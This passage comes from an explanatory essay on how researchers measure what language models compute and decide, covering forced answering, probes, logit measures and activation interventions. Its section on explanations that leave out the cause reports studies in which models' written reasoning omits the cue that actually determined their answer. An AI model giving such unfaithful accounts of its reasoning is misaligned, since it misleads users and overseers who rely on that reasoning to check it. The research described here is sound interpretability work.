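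The results depend on a task's difficulty as well as its type. *Reasoning Theater* compared forced answers with a second language model's guesses based on the unfinished reasoning. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B matched their final answers well before the second model could identify the answer from the text. On the much harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, forced answers started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the second model's guesses, so the written reasoning kept pace with the forced answers.

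The change is often abrupt. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. A Gemma 4 model often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. These figures don't show how often reasoning matters, because the researchers excluded every problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

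Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after this point epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. Their own test only partly supports this. They changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems and forced a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept: changes before the jump | Answer kept: changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

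The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model could still use that text. The comparison is also biased towards the conclusion, because the test of early changes removed all the later reasoning, which might have corrected some of the errors.

How a model was trained affects how often reasoning changes its answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions where reasoning usually brings little benefit, such as common-sense questions. Models trained to reason by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was for show, since a model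 can consider an alternative and return to its original answer.

### Whether an answer that can be read is a decision

Instead of forcing an answer, some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal vectors. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied probes to five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models just before the models began to reason. On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sport, the probes predicted the final yes-or-no answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

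A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to a decision. When a model compares several candidates in its reasoning, the vector just before a candidate's name has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name. To distinguish this information from a decision, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer, both at positions just before the model named a wrong candidate. They used artificial puzzles and kept only the reasoning chains that ended in the right answer.

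| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The vectors at these positions revealed what the model was about to write but almost nothing about its eventual conclusion. In Qwen3.5 4B, the probe for the final answer was right 18% of the time 16 tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, and 86% of the time one token before. To check whether the probe was too weak, the researchers added an artificial final-answer signal to the vectors. The probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength.

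This doesn't discredit every early reading. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with its thinking mode on, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The model, questions, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the researchers can't tell which difference reversed the result.

Studies also disagree partly because they take readings at different positions. *Why2Speak* (2026) took readings at four points in the reasoning of a model that can decline to act, and found that its decision formed late. The paper warns that a probe at the end of the reasoning may only pick up information copied from the explanation. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's choice of action well before it began reasoning, less well early in the reasoning, and well again towards the end. Either the choice became unsettled for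 a while during the reasoning, or the model stored it in a form that the probes missed.

Forced answering avoids some of these problems because the model itself produces the answer. But it only measures the answer the model would output if stopped at that point. That answer isn't evidence that the model would otherwise have stopped considering alternatives there.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

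A model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test in which they added a misleading cue to the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. They found that models could give plausible explanations that left out the cue that had determined the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues combined this test with forced answering. One cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option, and another was the option hidden in a block of metadata. When a cue changed the answer, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the cue's influence.

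The curve of an answer's probability over the course of the reasoning shows whether the reasoning moved the model toward that answer, but not whether it honestly described the cause. If a model follows a cue without acknowledging it, the probability of the cued answer should rise before the reasoning starts and then change little. The models trained with reinforcement learning showed this pattern, but they also showed it when their reasoning openly acknowledged the cue. In some of the models trained by imitation, reasoning that never mentioned the cue still raised the probability of the cued answer step by step.

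*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model strongly favoured one answer from the start. Unfaithful explanations were more common when its initial preference was weak. Researchers who treat an unchanged answer as a sign of an unfaithful explanation would therefore often pick the wrong cases.

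### Probabilities or answers to questions

If explanations are unreliable, scores may seem a better guide to what a model has learned. Hu and Levy (2023) make this case for knowledge of language in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Answering the question requires both grammatical knowledge and the ability to report it.

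Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompted answers on six models across four tasks, including choosing the more plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview") and the better of two sentences. Direct probabilities nearly always matched or beat the prompted answers. The two measures agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompted question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Their largest model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is now very old.

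*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

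Song and colleagues also tested whether models have special access to their own probabilities. If they do, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random seed. The study found no such advantage for grammar or word prediction. Asking a model which of two words it would be more likely to write is therefore a poor replacement for logits that an interface doesn't return.

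The same study weakens the claim that probabilities are the better measure. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately when their judgments were read directly from probabilities, but larger models did better when asked for a judgment.

Written answers also matter for a practical reason. A person who asks whether a sentence is grammatical receives the reply, so knowledge that affects only the probabilities does not help them. This is why a mismatch between first tokens and replies is important in a chat model. Hu and Levy accept that prompting is useful for open-ended responses and for questions that are hard to express as a comparison of probabilities.

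The right measure depends on the claim. If a model's probabilities reliably separate two sets of sentences, the model can tell them apart, whatever it replies when asked. A claim that the model gives good advice on grammar has to be tested on its written replies. When the probabilities are right and the replies are wrong, a different prompt or more training might bring the knowledge out.

### What the size of a logit might mean

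All these comparisons use probabilities or logit differences, which don't depend on the overall level of the logits. The essay *What does a language model model?* asks whether that level has a meaning. Adding 10 to every logit in the "The sky is" example left the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine the level. But a common measure of the level, the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, rose from 5.33 to 15.33.

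The essay discusses a proposal by Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) for detecting invented facts from this level. For a token x that the model has just written, they calculate

spilled energy = z_x − log Σ_y exp(z'_y)

Here z_x is the logit of x, and z' are the logits at the next position, after the model has read x. A large positive value means that x had a high logit but the logits after it are low overall, which is a warning sign under the proposal.

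Minut and colleagues justify this by treating a logit as a score for the whole text so far, in which case the two terms should match. The essay disputes that, because training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, however likely the preceding text is. It suggests that the measure might work for another reason. On familiar text, training has repeatedly raised the logit of the right token, which raises the total. On strange text, training hasn't done this, so the total may stay low. The logits could then partly reflect how likely the whole text is, even though training doesn't reward that.

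The essay leaves this question open, and a low total can also come from poor training on ordinary text. Testing the idea requires raw logits, because converting them to log probabilities removes their overall level.

### Tests that strengthen a claim

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort its support messages, and a researcher claims that the model marks a message as urgent because it reports an injury. The average logit difference is 2.0. The tests below are ordered from easiest to most demanding.

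Rewording the prompt shows whether the result is stable. The researcher can write 20 versions of the instructions, swap the order of the two labels, and see how much the difference between the labels' scores varies. If it ranges from 1.7 to 2.3, the preference probably comes from the message, but if it ranges from −1 to 4, the wording has a large effect. Prins and colleagues used four wordings and two orders for each pair, and in their nonsense-word task, accuracy was high in one order and dropped in the other.

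To test what the model responds to, the researcher should change the fact that ought to matter and, separately, details that ought not to. If replacing "I burned my hand" with "I lost my receipt" lowers the difference by 3.1 and removing the phone signature lowers it by 0.1, the claim that the model relied on the burn is much stronger. The replacement should be about as long and as natural as the original, because odd text alone can change the scores.

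This test shows what can influence an answer, which may include things that normally don't. Cox and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with "..." and found that in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. When they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models didn't need their own reasoning for those questions.

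Comparing the scores with replies sampled under the deployed system's normal settings, including any reasoning, shows whether the scores apply to that system. The contract question would fail this test because the direct score gave 0.70, but the figure after reasoning was 0.26. It is best to repeat the comparison with the altered messages, since a cue that affects the direct score may have no effect after reasoning.

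Intervening on activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, comes closest to testing the mechanism, but it requires open weights. Cox and colleagues took the direction that separated "yes" from "no" before the model began reasoning and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote. As a control, they added a vector of the same size at right angles to it. They needed the control because any large disturbance damages a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two options changes its answer about half the time. Pushing along the answer direction changed more answers than the control in every combination of model and task. In one case, a model pushed towards "yes" supported its new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

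That experiment shows that the direction can control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before reasoning, because the researchers applied the push to every token the model wrote, including the last ones. A stricter test would change only the vector from before the reasoning starts.

A good intervention should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello", but still continued the passage in Spanish. The representation therefore affected Claude's answers about the language without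 controlling which language it wrote in.

Swapping "France" for another country inside a model might change its answer about a capital only because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar. If so, swapping the capitals directly should work at least as well. The commentary reports that swapping the countries worked better in the middle layers, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital.

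A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the method may have missed the right vectors. Han and colleagues also tried to change answers this way, but their interventions didn't pass the checks they had set, so they drew no conclusion about whether a decision existed. For the support messages, the researcher could first confirm that the method changes the answer in a small model built to rely on injuries, then apply it to the model in use.
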